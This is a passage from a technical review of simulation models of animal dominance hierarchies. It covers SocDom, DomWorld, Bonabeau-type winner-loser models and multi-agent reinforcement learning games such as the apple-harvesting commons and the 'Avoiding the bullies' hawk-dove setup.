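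If f is 1, nothing specific to j remains, and i can tell j from other opponents only by the noisy cue. Agent i is then much like a Chicken Coop agent that sees a random number instead of its opponent's number. Some generalisation probably explains why the relations in Chicken Coop lined up into a hierarchy, but too much would prevent those relations from forming.

SocDom would be well suited to testing how much is needed, because an experimenter could make all agents equally strong, vary f and count the cycles. Both 2022 SocDom papers keep the standard deviation of fighting ability at 0.5. Their rankings could therefore be linear simply because the agents can be ranked by strength, whatever generalisation contributes.

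### Learning within a season, evolution between seasons

Rachum and colleagues chose their agents' learning rate, but in SocDom it evolves, together with f, γ, v and five other inherited traits. Fighting ability is not inherited. Each agent receives a random value at the start of its life, so evolution can only change how the agents learn and can't make them stronger.

An agent lives for one season in a group of eight and has up to ten contests with each of the others. Each round of fighting adds 1 to its damage if its opponent is equally strong, more if its opponent is stronger and less if its opponent is weaker. Damage reduces its fighting ability for the rest of the season and raises its risk of dying before it reproduces. The survivors produce offspring, which inherit their parents' learning traits with occasional mutations and are scattered at random over new groups. Because relatives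 do not stay together, an agent gains nothing by sparing the others in its group.

Each group has 16 offspring to distribute, an average of two per competitor. A contested share is allocated by rank, and the survivors split the rest equally. Leimar and Bshary studied 12 cases, combining three sizes of the contested share (20%, 50% and 100%) with four ways of distributing it over the ranks. The most even distribution declines linearly from the top rank to the bottom, and the most uneven gives all the contested offspring to the top agent.

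For each case, Leimar and Bshary simulated 2,000 groups at a time over periods of 5,000 generations, and repeated this at least 100 times to find the values at which the traits stopped evolving. Unlike Chicken Coop, these simulations show which way of learning would spread if agents with more offspring passed it on, and what kind of hierarchy such learners would form.

### Rank follows strength

A hierarchy formed in all 12 cases. Most pairs settled their relative rank in their first contest, and some lower-ranked agents yielded to certain higher-ranked ones from the start and never fought them.

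The average correlation between rank and fighting ability was between 0.85 and 0.89 in the nine cases where more than one rank received contested offspring, and between 0.75 and 0.80 where only the top rank did. Even a ranking that followed fighting ability exactly would give an average correlation of only about 0.95 in groups of eight, because ranks are evenly spaced and abilities are not.

The match isn't perfect for several reasons. The cue is partly noise, the penalty for a fight varies at random, and an agent that has just fought one opponent meets the next in a weaker condition. After a defeat, an agent can also give way to a different, weaker opponent that it could have beaten. The correlation is lower when only the top rank brings a reward. Leimar and Bshary explain that the order among the other agents then matters less and depends less on their strength.

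An agent's rank in SocDom therefore depends mostly on its fighting ability, whereas its rank in Chicken Coop depends on chance. An observer could not distinguish these cases from the win matrix alone and would need other evidence, such as a measure of strength taken outside the contests.

### Fights have to cost something

Damage affects an agent's fighting ability much more than its risk of death. If two equally strong agents fight for 25 rounds, each takes 25 units of damage. This lowers its fighting ability by 0.5, or one standard deviation, but adds only a 1% risk of death.

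Damage hurts the weaker of two agents more, because it widens the difference in their fighting ability and so increases the damage the weaker agent takes in later rounds. If the difference is 0.5 at the start of a fight, the weaker agent initially takes 1.65 units of damage per round and the stronger one 0.61. After 20 rounds the difference has grown to about 1.2, and the weaker agent takes about 3.4 units per round, about twice the initial amount. Leimar and Bshary call this a possible "cost explosion" and suggest that weak individuals limit their fighting to avoid it.

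Middle-ranked agents fought the most, but those at the bottom often took the most damage. When Leimar and Bshary made death the only penalty and raised its risk per unit of damage fivefold, agents fought more overall and far more of them died, probably more than biologists usually observe in nature.

When Leimar and Bshary removed both costs, no hierarchies formed. The agents kept fighting, and their number of offspring no longer depended on their fighting ability. Leimar and Bshary mention this result without presenting the data, but they had expected it, because agents have no reason to yield if fighting does no damage.

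The learning rule still penalized fighting in these runs, so the agents had a reason to learn to yield. But the penalty is only a learning signal, and evolution can change how agents respond to it. If fights are harmless, an agent that inherits a tendency to keep fighting despite the penalty loses nothing and keeps its chance of a high rank. If a programmer fixed the learning traits by hand and kept the penalty, a hierarchy might well form even where evolving learners produce none.

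### Staying in or opting out

An agent that has lost many contests is probably weak, so a later defeat does not prove that the earlier ones affected its behaviour. Leimar and Bshary removed this ambiguity in a simulated experiment by matching each agent that survived to the end of the season with a new, inexperienced opponent of exactly equal strength. The surviving agent had recovered from its injuries but remembered what it had learned.

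Agents from the top ranks won more than half of these contests, a winner effect. Agents from lower ranks lost more than half, and this loser effect was considerably stronger. Although top-ranked agents had often taken less damage than others in their own groups, they took the most against their equals, because winning had made them willing to fight hard.

The strength of the loser effect depended on what a low-ranked agent could still gain. In one case, the top rank receives all the contested offspring, but only 20% are contested. If all eight agents survive, the top one has 4.8 offspring and each of the others has 1.6. A weak agent gains nothing by climbing from eighth place to fifth, and it risks its 1.6 offspring with every fight. Here evolution favoured strong generalisation of defeats, so a few losses were enough to make an agent give way to everyone, which Leimar and Bshary call opting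 out.

If instead agents must compete for all offspring and the number they get rises steadily with rank, an agent near the bottom gains from every place it climbs and has no guaranteed offspring if it stops competing. Loser effects were weaker in this case, and low-ranked agents kept competing. The terms "stay-in" and "opt-out" describe the two ends of a range.

*Models of winner and loser effects* compared combinations of the two effects, and its results support part of this account. When winner effects were weak and loser effects were strong, groups formed a hierarchy with less harm and ranks stayed stable. The opposite combination made the group more aggressive and disrupted the hierarchy. SocDom adds an explanation of when selection on individuals would produce the first combination, since a benefit to the group does not guarantee that it would.

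With opting out, the strongest fighters still take the top places, but the order below them becomes less distinct and more pairs never fight. Many data sets on real animals also contain pairs with no recorded contest, and Leimar and Bshary predict that such pairs are more common where the opt-out effect is strong. They consider the existing data on the contests and offspring of low-ranked animals insufficient to test this.

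### When dominants can raise the value of rank

In *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, Leimar and Bshary (2022) let the agents influence how many offspring each rank receives, which the experimenters had previously fixed in advance. Once a hierarchy has formed, each agent can reduce the resources of those below it, for example by keeping them away from food or mates. Doing so uses up some of its own resources. How strongly an agent interferes is another inherited trait.

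The benefit of interfering with a neighbour depends on whom the agent competes with. Under purely local competition, the group produces a fixed number of offspring, so when a subordinate has fewer, others in the group have more. Under purely global competition, an agent's number of offspring depends only on its own resources, so interfering with a neighbour is wasted effort.

The simulation results were consistent with this reasoning. On a scale where 0 means no interference, the trait evolved to 0.02 under global competition, 6.8 under local competition, and 0.8 halfway between the two. At 6.8, dominants prevented most other agents from obtaining contested matings. High rank became valuable largely because high-ranking agents made the lower ranks worse. When Leimar and Bshary greatly increased the penalty for interfering and made interference much less effective, it nearly disappeared even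 under local competition.

When damage from fighting also made an agent a worse parent, agents fought less, but interference and the inequality between ranks hardly changed. Agents fought about a tenth as much under global competition with this parenting effect as under local competition without it. The learning traits that evolved in these two cases help explain the difference.

| Evolved trait | Local competition, no parenting cost | Global competition, parenting cost |
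|---|---|---|
| Generalisation f | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Learning rate α | 22.5 | 134.8 |
| Starting preference for pressing | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Reliance on the cue γ | 0.68 | 2.50 |
| Perceived reward for pressing v | 0.95 | 0.57 |

When v is 0.57, an agent must be stronger than its opponent by 0.56 for fighting to be worth more to it than yielding. Only about 43% of random pairs differ by that much, compared with 94% that exceed the threshold for a v of 0.95. In pairs below the threshold, both agents get a negative reward from fighting.

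The agents in the second column also learn faster from a bad fight and pay more attention to signs of strength. If the cue is unfavourable by two standard deviations, they press with a probability of 64% in their first round, compared with 99% for agents in the first column. This fits Leimar and Bshary's finding that pairs that never fought were most common under global competition with a parenting cost, usually when a low-ranked agent met a higher-ranked one.

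The starting preferences are high in both columns. An agent with a preference of 5.5 presses 99.6% of the time before it has learned anything, so a loser effect hardly shows in its first move. If defeats have lowered its shared weight by 4 and f is 0.25, its preference towards a stranger falls to 4.5 and it still presses 98.9% of the time. But under the standard update, the effect of a losing round is proportional to 1 − p, which has risen from 0.4% to 1.1%. Each losing round therefore has almost three times the effect, and the agent gives up after fewer than half as many rounds.

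The same factor limits the winner effect, because an agent that already presses almost every time can hardly press more after a win. This is probably one reason loser effects were stronger than winner effects in these simulations.

Evidence from animals is mixed but gives the model some support. Leimar and Bshary cite studies of baboons in which high-ranking animals recovered better from wounds, which fits their own result that top ranks suffer less damage. Stress hormone measurements suggest that high rank may be more taxing for males. An earlier model of primate groups also predicts that dominants put more effort into conflict than subordinates do. Few studies have measured how local competition is in real species.

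### Learners as an opportunity for others

An agent that doesn't learn can exploit one that does. McNamara and colleagues illustrate this with a group of five agents that repeatedly choose between two actions. Each agent receives one point for every other member that chose the opposite action. If all five choose at random, each gets 2 points on average.

Suppose one member always chooses the second action and the other four learn. The learners shift towards the first action until both actions are equally good for them, which happens when they choose the first two-thirds of the time. They still get 2 points each, but the member that never changes gets 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, because its consistency has led the others to choose the opposite action more often.

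McNamara and colleagues found that evolution may favour inherited differences in how agents learn, because an agent does better by being extreme in one direction if others go in the opposite direction. In their hawk-dove simulations, however, this selection pressure was very weak. It also declines as groups grow, because each agent then has less influence on what the others learn. The simulated agents keep one preference for all opponents, so they can't form dominance relations with particular individuals. The argument still applies to the evolution of SocDom's learning traits, since a more persistent agent can teach others to yield.

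Learning had a clearer effect on fighting ability. McNamara and colleagues let ability evolve, with good fighters at a disadvantage outside the contests. The population settled at a single best level when individuals could not learn. Learning allowed worse fighters to spread, and the population came to include a distinct group of very poor fighters who quickly learned not to play hawk. They avoided both the disadvantage of being strong and the fights in which they would have needed strength.

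SocDom starts with differences in ability and shows how learning turns them into rank, whereas in this later model learning also helps create the differences. A strong correlation between rank and ability would not by itself reveal whether learning had helped create the differences, because a population may contain weak fighters because they can learn to yield. The advantage of being weak was much larger when McNamara and colleagues also gave weak fighters an initial reluctance to play hawk. They expect weakness and this reluctance to evolve together, but did not simulate this.

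## DomWorld: rankings from self-reinforcing wins

Unlike SocDom agents, which learn from rewards and penalties, DomWorld agents receive neither and have no policy to improve. Each agent has a number that represents its power to win, and this number rises when the agent wins and falls when it loses. Agents that start out equal still end up in a stable, nearly linear ranking. DomWorld is a useful contrast to Chicken Coop because it produces the same kind of order without reward.

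### How a win feeds the next one

Hemelrijk (1999), in *An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies*, gives every agent a dominance value, DOM. When agent i attacks agent j, i wins with probability

p = DOM_i / (DOM_i + DOM_j).

The program then updates both values:

new DOM_i = DOM_i + StepDom × (W − p)

new DOM_j = DOM_j − StepDom × (W − p).

W is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost. StepDom represents the intensity of aggression and determines how much a single fight counts.

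Suppose agents i and j both start at 10 and StepDom is 1. i has a 0.50 chance of winning the first fight. If it wins, it gains 0.5 points and j loses 0.5, so i's chance in the next fight is 10.5/20, or 0.525. A second win gives i another 0.475 points and raises its chance to about 0.55. If j had won the second fight instead, i would have lost 0.525 points and its chance would have dropped to just under 0.50. An upset changes the values more than an expected result does, which is why Hemelrijk calls the rule a "damped positive feedback".

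The update has the same form as Elo's, with StepDom in place of k. An Elo rating is only calculated from results, but a dominance value also influences the result of the next interaction.

On average, a fight leaves the values unchanged, because the favourite's frequent small gains exactly balance the underdog's rare large ones. The gap between two agents therefore grows and shrinks by chance, whereas in the gradient equations for Chicken it grows steadily. The gap changes less as the outcome becomes more certain, so a pair that has drifted far apart tends to stay apart. The product p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the outcome is. In an isolated pair, it shrinks on average by a fraction (StepDom / total DOM)² per fight. With a total of 20, it takes about 280 fights to halve when StepDom is 1, but only about three when StepDom is 9.

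Hemelrijk compared "fierce" groups, with a StepDom of 0.8 for females and 1.0 for males, with "mild" groups, with 0.1 and 0.2. Each group had eight agents, and she ran each kind ten times. Fierce groups developed larger differences in dominance value and more one-sided attacks. Males started with a value of 16 and females with 8, yet females came to outrank more males in fierce groups than in mild ones, because a larger StepDom makes it easier for chance to overturn an initial advantage.

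An agent that sees no one nearby moves towards the others, and one with another agent in its personal space may attack. The winner of a fight advances and the loser flees. In fierce groups, agents that usually lost therefore ended up at the edge and dominant agents in the centre, where they met others more often and attacked more.

### When wins fade

Eric Bonabeau and colleagues had proposed a related model in which the effects of past fights wear off. *Dominance Orders in Animal Societies* (Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg, 1999) describes the idea as double reinforcement, a winner effect combined with a loser effect, and traces it to data on wasps.

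Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, worked out when this process produces a ranking. Each agent has a score h, and A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−η(h_A − h_B))).

The winner's score rises by 1 and the loser's falls by F. All scores also shrink by a fraction μ each time step. In Lacasa and Luque's reference case, η = 1, F = 1 and μ = 0.1.

Suppose A has a small lead x over B. Its chance of winning is about 1/2 + x/4, and a fight changes the lead by +2 or −2, so a fight increases the lead by x on average. If the two fight with probability ρ in each time step, fighting multiplies the lead by 1 + ρ on average, and fading multiplies it by 0.9. The lead grows only if 0.9(1 + ρ) exceeds 1, which means ρ must be above about 0.11. Below that rate, the agents return to equality. At higher rates, the equations predict that the dominant agent wins 73% of fights when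 ρ is 0.12 and 97% when it is 0.2.

In a very large group, the threshold is about 0.22. A leader there typically faces an opponent with an average score, whereas in a pair the opponent's score falls by as much as the leader's rises.

In the original Bonabeau model, agents walk on a grid and fight when they meet, so crowding determines how often they fight. Stauffer, in *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, explains that agents at low density forget each fight before the next, while at high density the memories add up. Malarz, in *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph*, reports a similar transition when any agent can meet any other, so the transition does not depend on space. Dominance values in DomWorld do not fade, so rare fights only delay the ranking.

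Stauffer also changed the model so that each result counts for more when the society is already unequal. His simulations showed a sharp transition from equality to hierarchy as density increased. But Lacasa and Luque proved that, for two agents, equality is stable at every density in this variant. Stauffer's simulations had set inequality to its maximum for the first ten steps, which allowed a hierarchy to start forming. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) concludes that equality and hierarchy can both be stable, and that the starting conditions determine which one occurs. A group that stays equal in one experiment might therefore have kept a hierarchy if it had started with one.

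### DomWorld against real hens

Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk compared DomWorld with the 14 groups of four hens that Rachum and colleagues also used. They ran the model 14 times, each with four equal agents and 518 fights, the average number per hen group. They then removed one component at a time. In one version, agents fought randomly chosen opponents instead of their neighbours. In another, dominance values stayed fixed at their levels from the end of the full runs, so winning no longer had any effect.

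The table shows how often the most recent results formed a linear hierarchy, along with three other measures. A pair-flip, as before, is a reversal within a pair. A burst is two or more consecutive attacks by one agent on the same opponent. The steepness values are converted to the scale used earlier, which has a maximum of 1.

| | Full model | Random opponents | Fixed values | Hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
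| Linear hierarchy | 98% | 99% | 96% | about 98% |
| Steepness | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 | about 0.87 |
| Pair-flips | 3.9% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 2% |
| Fights in bursts | 52% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk had raised StepDom to 9 to make the full model match the hens' linearity, so the agreement in the first row was guaranteed. At that setting, if two agents with dominance values of 10 fight, the winner's chance of winning their next fight rises from 0.50 to 0.725.

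The other rows are better evidence because van Haeringen and Hemelrijk did not tune the model to match them. They conclude that spatial interaction is essential for a highly linear and stable hierarchy. Their results support the claim about stability, since pair-flips were twice as common with random opponents. But linearity was slightly higher without spatial interaction, at 99%.

Space also accounts for most of the bursts. In the full model, two agents that have just fought are still close together and often fight again. If a program instead picks one of the six pairs at random for each fight, the same pair comes up twice in a row a sixth of the time. Allowing for pair-flips, this chance repetition alone would put about 28% of fights in bursts, which matches the figure for random opponents.

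The version with fixed values is harder to interpret because its agents began with differences that self-reinforcing wins had created in the full runs. It shows that such differences can maintain a linear order without further reinforcement, but not that the order could have formed without any reinforcement.

The model also did not reproduce some features of the hens' behaviour. When the model's hierarchy was not linear, it usually consisted of three agents in a cycle above a shared subordinate, while the hens also formed other cyclic patterns. About half of the hens' pair-flips occurred in the first 60 interactions, compared with 9% in the model. The longest burst among the hens was about 120 pecks, compared with 17 fights in DomWorld. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest that this is partly because a caged hen can't flee, whereas a DomWorld agent has unlimited space.

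### Chase's objection

Ivan Chase and Brent Lindquist object that winner and loser effects predict what happens in isolated pairs but not in groups. Their main experimental evidence comes from the cichlid fish described earlier, which showed a strong loser effect in pairs that largely disappeared in groups of four. They had also compared the main mathematical components of three winner-loser models, including Bonabeau's and DomWorld, with measurements from the hens and found poor fits. They suggested that hens actively keep their hierarchy linear, for example by inferring that A outranks C when A beats B and B beats C.

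Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk reply that this comparison left out the spatial part of DomWorld, and that the complete model reproduces much of the hens' behaviour without such inference. But their own version without space was 99% linear, so the high StepDom explains the linearity better than space does. They also did not test whether a win changes a hen's later chances as much as a StepDom of 9 requires. They therefore show that self-reinforcing wins could produce the hens' order, but Chase and Lindquist question whether such wins actually produce it in real hens.

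The fish lost 87% of contests in pairs but 59% in groups, a drop that may make the objection look stronger than it is. In a group, some of a loser's later opponents have also lost. If half of them had, and contests between two losers were even, the loser would lose 68.5% of its contests even if the loser effect were as strong as in pairs. That would explain much, but not all, of the drop.

Chase and Lindquist instead propose two rules: every pair interacts, and cycles turn into transitive triads much faster than the reverse. At each step, their simulation picks a random triad and converts it with a probability set for its type. In a group of five, if cycles convert with probability 0.95 and transitive triads with probability 0.008, the hierarchy is linear 90.5% of the time. With seven members, the probability for transitive triads must fall to 0.002 for a similar result.

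The hens fit these rules. Of 56 triads, 15 formed a cycle at some point. A cycle lasted an average of 5.2 interactions in the group, compared with 54.3 for a transitive arrangement. But much simpler agents would fit them too. Suppose four agents have fixed strengths, the stronger wins 98% of fights, and pairs meet at random. A cycle then forms only when a weaker agent beats a stronger one, and it usually disappears when the same pair next meets. Cycles would last about six fights on average and transitive arrangements about 60. The two rules therefore describe how the hierarchy changes without identifying what the birds do to change it.

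Fixed differences in strength don't fully explain the hierarchies either, since most of the cichlid groups formed a different one when researchers reunited them. Chase and Lindquist claim that strength and past results explain a limited part of what happens in a group.

### Talent and reinforcement together

Pósfai and D'Souza (*Talent and experience shape competitive social hierarchies*, 2018) combined the two explanations by adding a fixed talent to each agent's score in Bonabeau's model. With weak reinforcement, the more talented of two agents always ends up dominant. Strong reinforcement makes the relation more stable because the dominant agent wins more reliably, but it also lets the less talented agent stay dominant if it gets ahead first.

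They then simulated groups of 100 agents, repeatedly removing a random agent and adding a newcomer at the bottom. In this version, the agent with the higher sum of score and talent always wins. An agent therefore overtakes the one directly above it only if its talent is greater by more than a fixed margin, which represents the advantage of already ranking higher.

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and three neighbours, from highest to lowest rank, have talents of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7. The lowest-ranked agent's talent exceeds the middle agent's by only 0.4, and the middle agent's exceeds the highest-ranked agent's by only 0.3, so the ranking doesn't change. If the middle agent leaves, the lowest-ranked agent's talent exceeds that of its new neighbour by 0.7, and it overtakes that neighbour. Further reversals can follow.

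Removing an agent caused no reversals when talent or experience alone determined rank. Reversals were most common when both mattered about equally. Pósfai and D'Souza showed that for a broad class of talent distributions, at most about 29% of removals trigger a reversal. They also cite an experiment that introduced macaques to a group one at a time. Rank and time in the group had a correlation of 0.61, which they take as a sign that some real groups fall between the talent-only and experience-only cases.

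In the same range, the higher-ranked agent is the less talented one in more than half of adjacent pairs, even though talent and rank are positively correlated across the whole group. Such a pair lasts until one of the two leaves, because any newcomer that can pass the lower agent can also pass the upper one and so doesn't end up between them.

Mao and Tino describe another kind of reinforcement in their February 2026 foraging model. They say that more able agents are more likely to lead their group as its "speaker", and that leading in turn reinforces an agent's standing. But in the current version of the model, an agent's standing is its ability, which it inherits and keeps for life, so any reinforcement has to work through survival and reproduction.

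Their formula for sharing food also gives the speaker little advantage. Agent i receives

(1 + d × α_i) / Σ(1 + d × α_k),

where α is ability and d measures how far the group supports the speaker. Since abilities are around 100, the 1 hardly matters and d nearly cancels out. Each agent gets almost exactly its share of the group's total ability, whoever speaks. Standing clearly leads to leadership in this model, but leadership adds little to standing. Unlike a win in DomWorld, being chosen as speaker doesn't directly make an agent more likely to be chosen again.

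### Telling the mechanisms apart

Chicken Coop and DomWorld both produce linear hierarchies in well over 90% of cases, although Chicken Coop agents learn from reward and DomWorld agents follow a fixed feedback rule. A linearity index therefore can't distinguish the two mechanisms, and smaller patterns in the hierarchy may not either.

In *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors* (2023), Hermanussen, Dammhahn and colleagues simulated 12 competitors with tokens that represented fighting ability. In each contest, the program drew two tokens from the pair's combined supply. A competitor won if both tokens were its own, and the contest was a draw if each competitor owned one. In one version, all competitors started with the same number of tokens, but winners gained a token and losers gave one up. In another, one competitor started with more tokens than the rest.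 The researchers found very similar triad patterns in both versions, with many transitive triads and almost no cycles.

Bonabeau and colleagues warn that pre-existing differences could explain an observed winner effect equally well. Suppose half the agents are strong and win 80% of their contests, while the other half are weak and win 20%. An agent that has just won is probably strong, so it has a 68% chance of winning again, even though the first win did not affect the second contest.

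An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing agents at random and making them win, for example by programming their opponents to yield. Other interventions further distinguish the mechanisms. The table lists the expected results for agents with fixed strengths, DomWorld agents that always attack whoever is near, and Chicken Coop agents.

| Intervention | Fixed strengths | DomWorld | Chicken Coop |
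|---|---|---|---|
| Erase everything acquired and start again | The same order returns | A new order forms | A new order forms |
| Make random agents win | No later effect | They win more against everyone | They press more against those opponents, and perhaps others |
| Hide opponents' identities | No effect | No effect | Individual relations break down |
| Make fighting pay better than yielding | No effect | No effect | All agents learn to press |

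Changing the payoffs is the most direct test of whether a ranking depends on reward. If Chicken Coop's payoff for a fight rose from −10 to −1, fighting would be better than yielding, which gives −2. Every agent would then do best to press against all the others, and the hierarchy should dissolve. The experiment would have to run long enough for the agents to learn this, since subordinates rarely try pressing.

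## When agents can shut rivals out or avoid them

Chicken Coop pairs agents at random, so the lowest-ranked agent can't avoid the highest-ranked one. Two other simulations gave agents some control over whom they met. In one, agents could knock rivals out of play and guard an area, which made their rewards more unequal. In the other, agents chose whom to visit, and most learned to stay away from the strongest.

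### Guarding a patch of apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) placed 12 deep Q-networks on a grid where they earned reward by collecting apples. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. The chance per step is 10% with more than four apples within two squares, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. If agents strip a patch, it therefore stays bare until the next episode, but an agent that holds back may just leave more apples for the others.

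Agents could also fire a beam that removed anyone in its path for 25 of the episode's 1,000 steps. A hit affected scores only indirectly, because the target lost time it could have spent collecting apples and the shooter lost some time aiming.

On an open map, the agents first learned not to use the beam, because it brought them nothing. After about 900 episodes, they collected so well that they wiped out the apples, and their harvest fell to less than half of what they had gathered by moving at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that tagging a rival left more apples for themselves. As tagging spread, fewer agents were collecting at any one time, so the harvest recovered.

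In a second experiment, only one of the 12 agents could use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, where it harvested sustainably and collected more than they did. But the experimenters had given it this advantage, and the other 11 could not fight back.

Perolat and colleagues then let everyone tag again, on four maps that differed in how easily an agent could guard an area. Walls divided the first map into regions with one entrance each. The second had the same layout, but apples grew closer together in one region and so came back faster. The third had two extra entrances per region, and the fourth had no inner walls. To compare the maps, the researchers calculated equality as

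E = 1 − Σ|R_i − R_j| / (2N Σ R_i),

where R_i is agent i's total reward in an episode, N is the number of agents, and the first sum covers every ordered pair. E is 1 if all agents earn the same. If one agent collects 120 apples and the other 11 collect 20 each, E is 0.73, and if one agent takes everything, it is 0.08.

Rewards were more unequal on the maps with single entrances. But E would also be 0.73 if a different agent collected the 120 apples in each episode, so it doesn't show whether the same agent stayed ahead. To find out, Perolat and colleagues picked the most successful agent of the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. On the map with equal regions, the first agent to learn to exclude others took most of the rewards for a long time, but its lead eventually disappeared. On the map with one richer region, the others never caught up. With more entrances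 or no walls, being first brought no lasting advantage.

The difference between the first two maps probably comes from what an agent can still gain if it learns to guard an entrance late. When all the regions are equally good, it can take another one and do just as well. But when one region is better, a late learner can get it only by driving out the agent that already holds it.

### Whether the leader was dominant

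The leader's high reward does not show that it dominated any other agent, because it might have settled in a good spot that no other agent tried to enter. The published measures include how much the agents collected, when they collected it and how long they spent out of play, but none records which agent yielded to which.

A test would need a record of who tagged whom and what each agent was doing at the time. It would also need to record each time an agent approached a guarded entrance and turned back without being hit. In a well-established dominance relation, these encounters would be the most common kind of contest, and a log of tags would miss them all.

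The agents also could not recognize individuals, because every rival appeared in the same red. They could still learn to avoid any agent standing in a doorway. The advantage would then come from the place, as in the early butterfly experiment, where whichever male held the sunlit spot won. An experimenter could check this by swapping the usual holder of the entrance with one of the excluded agents. If the agent now inside kept the usual holder out, their relation would depend on position.

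Clear exclusion between pairs of agents might not produce a full ranking. Suppose four agents each hold a region and jointly keep out the other eight, while the holders leave one another alone and the outsiders have no settled relations among themselves. Only 32 of the 66 pairs have a dominance relation. If the rest are counted as ties, Landau's h would be 0.67, well above the average of 0.23 when the dominant agent in each pair is chosen at random, even though the group has only two classes.

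Perolat and colleagues also estimated how much reward agents would get if each chose between a policy that tags and one that doesn't. Late in training, the tagging policy earned more however many others tagged. This made tagging a dominant strategy in the game-theoretic sense, unlike pressing in Chicken. All agents would end up tagging, although their average reward was highest when seven of them did not. An agent therefore has little reason to become subordinate everywhere. But an agent that tags can still avoid a particular doorway, so the estimate does not rule out dominance in particular places.

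### What later studies of the commons record

Researchers at DeepMind later added the game to a standard test collection, described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). One version has rooms that a single agent can defend. In another, called Partnership, a room has two entrances and needs two agents to hold it. Each has to trust its partner to guard the other entrance and not to take too many apples.

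Partnerships can make pairwise measures of dominance misleading. If A and B can keep C out only by working together, a win matrix may still show each of them as dominant over C. Testing each partner alone against C would show whether either is dominant without the other's help.

Agapiou and colleagues note that agents could avoid inequality by taking turns in the rooms, but say they had never seen agents learn to do this spontaneously. The collection's main score would not reward turn-taking either, because it is the average reward of the agents under test, however that reward is distributed. Later work has also focused on averages. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a high average score for five copies of one trained agent, which share an open map with two agents that exploit others. This score does not show which copy gave way to which.

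*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) uses a related game in which an agent loses 1 point each time it fires and 50 each time it is hit. Gao and Ventresca gave agents positions in a social network and made them value certain neighbours' rewards as well as their own. An agent's position and preferences affected how often it fired. Without a network, five agents earned almost identical rewards throughout training. The researchers counted each agent's shots but not whom it shot at, so firing 40 times at one rival would look the same as firing ten times at each of four.

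*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to the necessary data. It uses the game Partnership with four agents, each aiming to collect an apple and never be hit, and records which agent each shot hit. Also recording who fired each shot would produce a win matrix, though it would still omit contests that ended without a shot.

Agents can also divide space into territories without excluding rivals or taking territory from them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model wrote the agents' policies as code. With detailed feedback, it produced a policy that assigned every square to the nearest agent and never fired the beam.

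### Limiting who meets whom

Limiting which agents meet can affect their behaviour even if they don't choose their opponents. Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks*, arranged 99 equally strong learners in a ring, where each played hawk-dove only with its nearest neighbours. The learners could not recognise individuals and tended to divide into hawks and doves, as in other populations without recognition. They divided faster when each had few neighbours.

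Their payoffs help explain why. An agent gained 1 point for a win and lost 2 for losing a fight. In the standard version of the game, if one of an agent's four neighbours switches from dove to hawk, the agent's advantage from playing hawk falls by an average of 0.25 points per contest. With 98 neighbours, it falls by only 0.01, which is easily lost in the ordinary variation in results. Agents with fewer neighbours also kept their roles for longer.

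### Hosts, visitors and bullies

In *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021), each of 20 agents chooses one other agent to visit in each round, and the two play a game of Chicken. An agent can't turn visitors away, and it may host many times in a round or not at all.

An agent receives T = 1 for pressing against an opponent that yields, R = 0.6 if both yield, and S = 0.4 for yielding to an opponent that presses. Each agent also has a rank from 1 to 20. If both press, the higher-ranked agent receives f and the other receives nothing. The researchers varied f from 0, where rank makes no difference, to 1, where pressing earns the higher-ranked agent the same amount whether or not its opponent yields.

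Agents learn by the Roth-Erev rule, named after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. An agent keeps a weight w for each option and chooses option s with probability

(1 − ε) w_s / Σw + ε / (number of options),

where ε is a small rate of random errors. After each round, all the weights shrink by a fraction δ, here 1%, and the chosen option gains the payoff π:

new w_s = (1 − δ) w_s + π.

Suppose a visitor's weights for hawk and dove are both 1. If it plays hawk and the host yields, its weights become 1.99 and 0.99, and apart from errors it will play hawk 67% of the time on its next visit. If it plays hawk and loses a fight, both weights become 0.99 and its behaviour doesn't change. Under this rule, an action that turns out badly becomes less likely only as other actions earn more.

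Every agent has one pair of hawk and dove weights for hosting and another for visiting. It also has one weight per agent for deciding whom to visit. It can therefore learn to avoid a particular agent, but it can't learn to play hawk against one visitor and dove against another.

Because the agents distinguish the two roles, they can settle every contest by a convention. Under an ownership convention, the host presses and the visitor yields. Under a host-guest convention, they do the reverse. With either convention, an agent that hosts as often as it visits averages 0.7 points per contest, compared with the 0.5 it would average at the symmetric equilibrium, where all agents press half the time and rank has no effect. A pair that follows the convention has no dominance relation, because each agent wins when it has the favoured role.

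### When the strongest abandon the convention

Foley and colleagues first gave agents fixed ranks at random and let them meet at random. Under the convention, an agent yields in one of its roles and gets 0.4 because its opponent presses. The top-ranked agent would win any fight, so by pressing it would get f, the payoff for winning a fight. Once f reaches 0.4, it has no reason to yield in either role. If its opponent yields, pressing also gets it more, 1 instead of 0.6. Foley and colleagues call agents that press in both roles bullies.

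The supplement to *Avoiding the bullies* extends the argument to the other ranks. With 20 agents, the agent ranked i outranks a random opponent with probability (20 − i)/19. If the opponent presses, agent i can expect f × (20 − i)/19 from pressing and 0.4 from yielding. This gives the following numbers of agents for whom pressing is best, or at least never worse, whatever the others do.

| Value of f | Agents for whom pressing is best |
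|---|---|
| 0.3 | None |
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 9 |
| 0.76 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 12 |

The first bully appears at f = 0.4 in a group of any size, because the top agent always outranks everybody.

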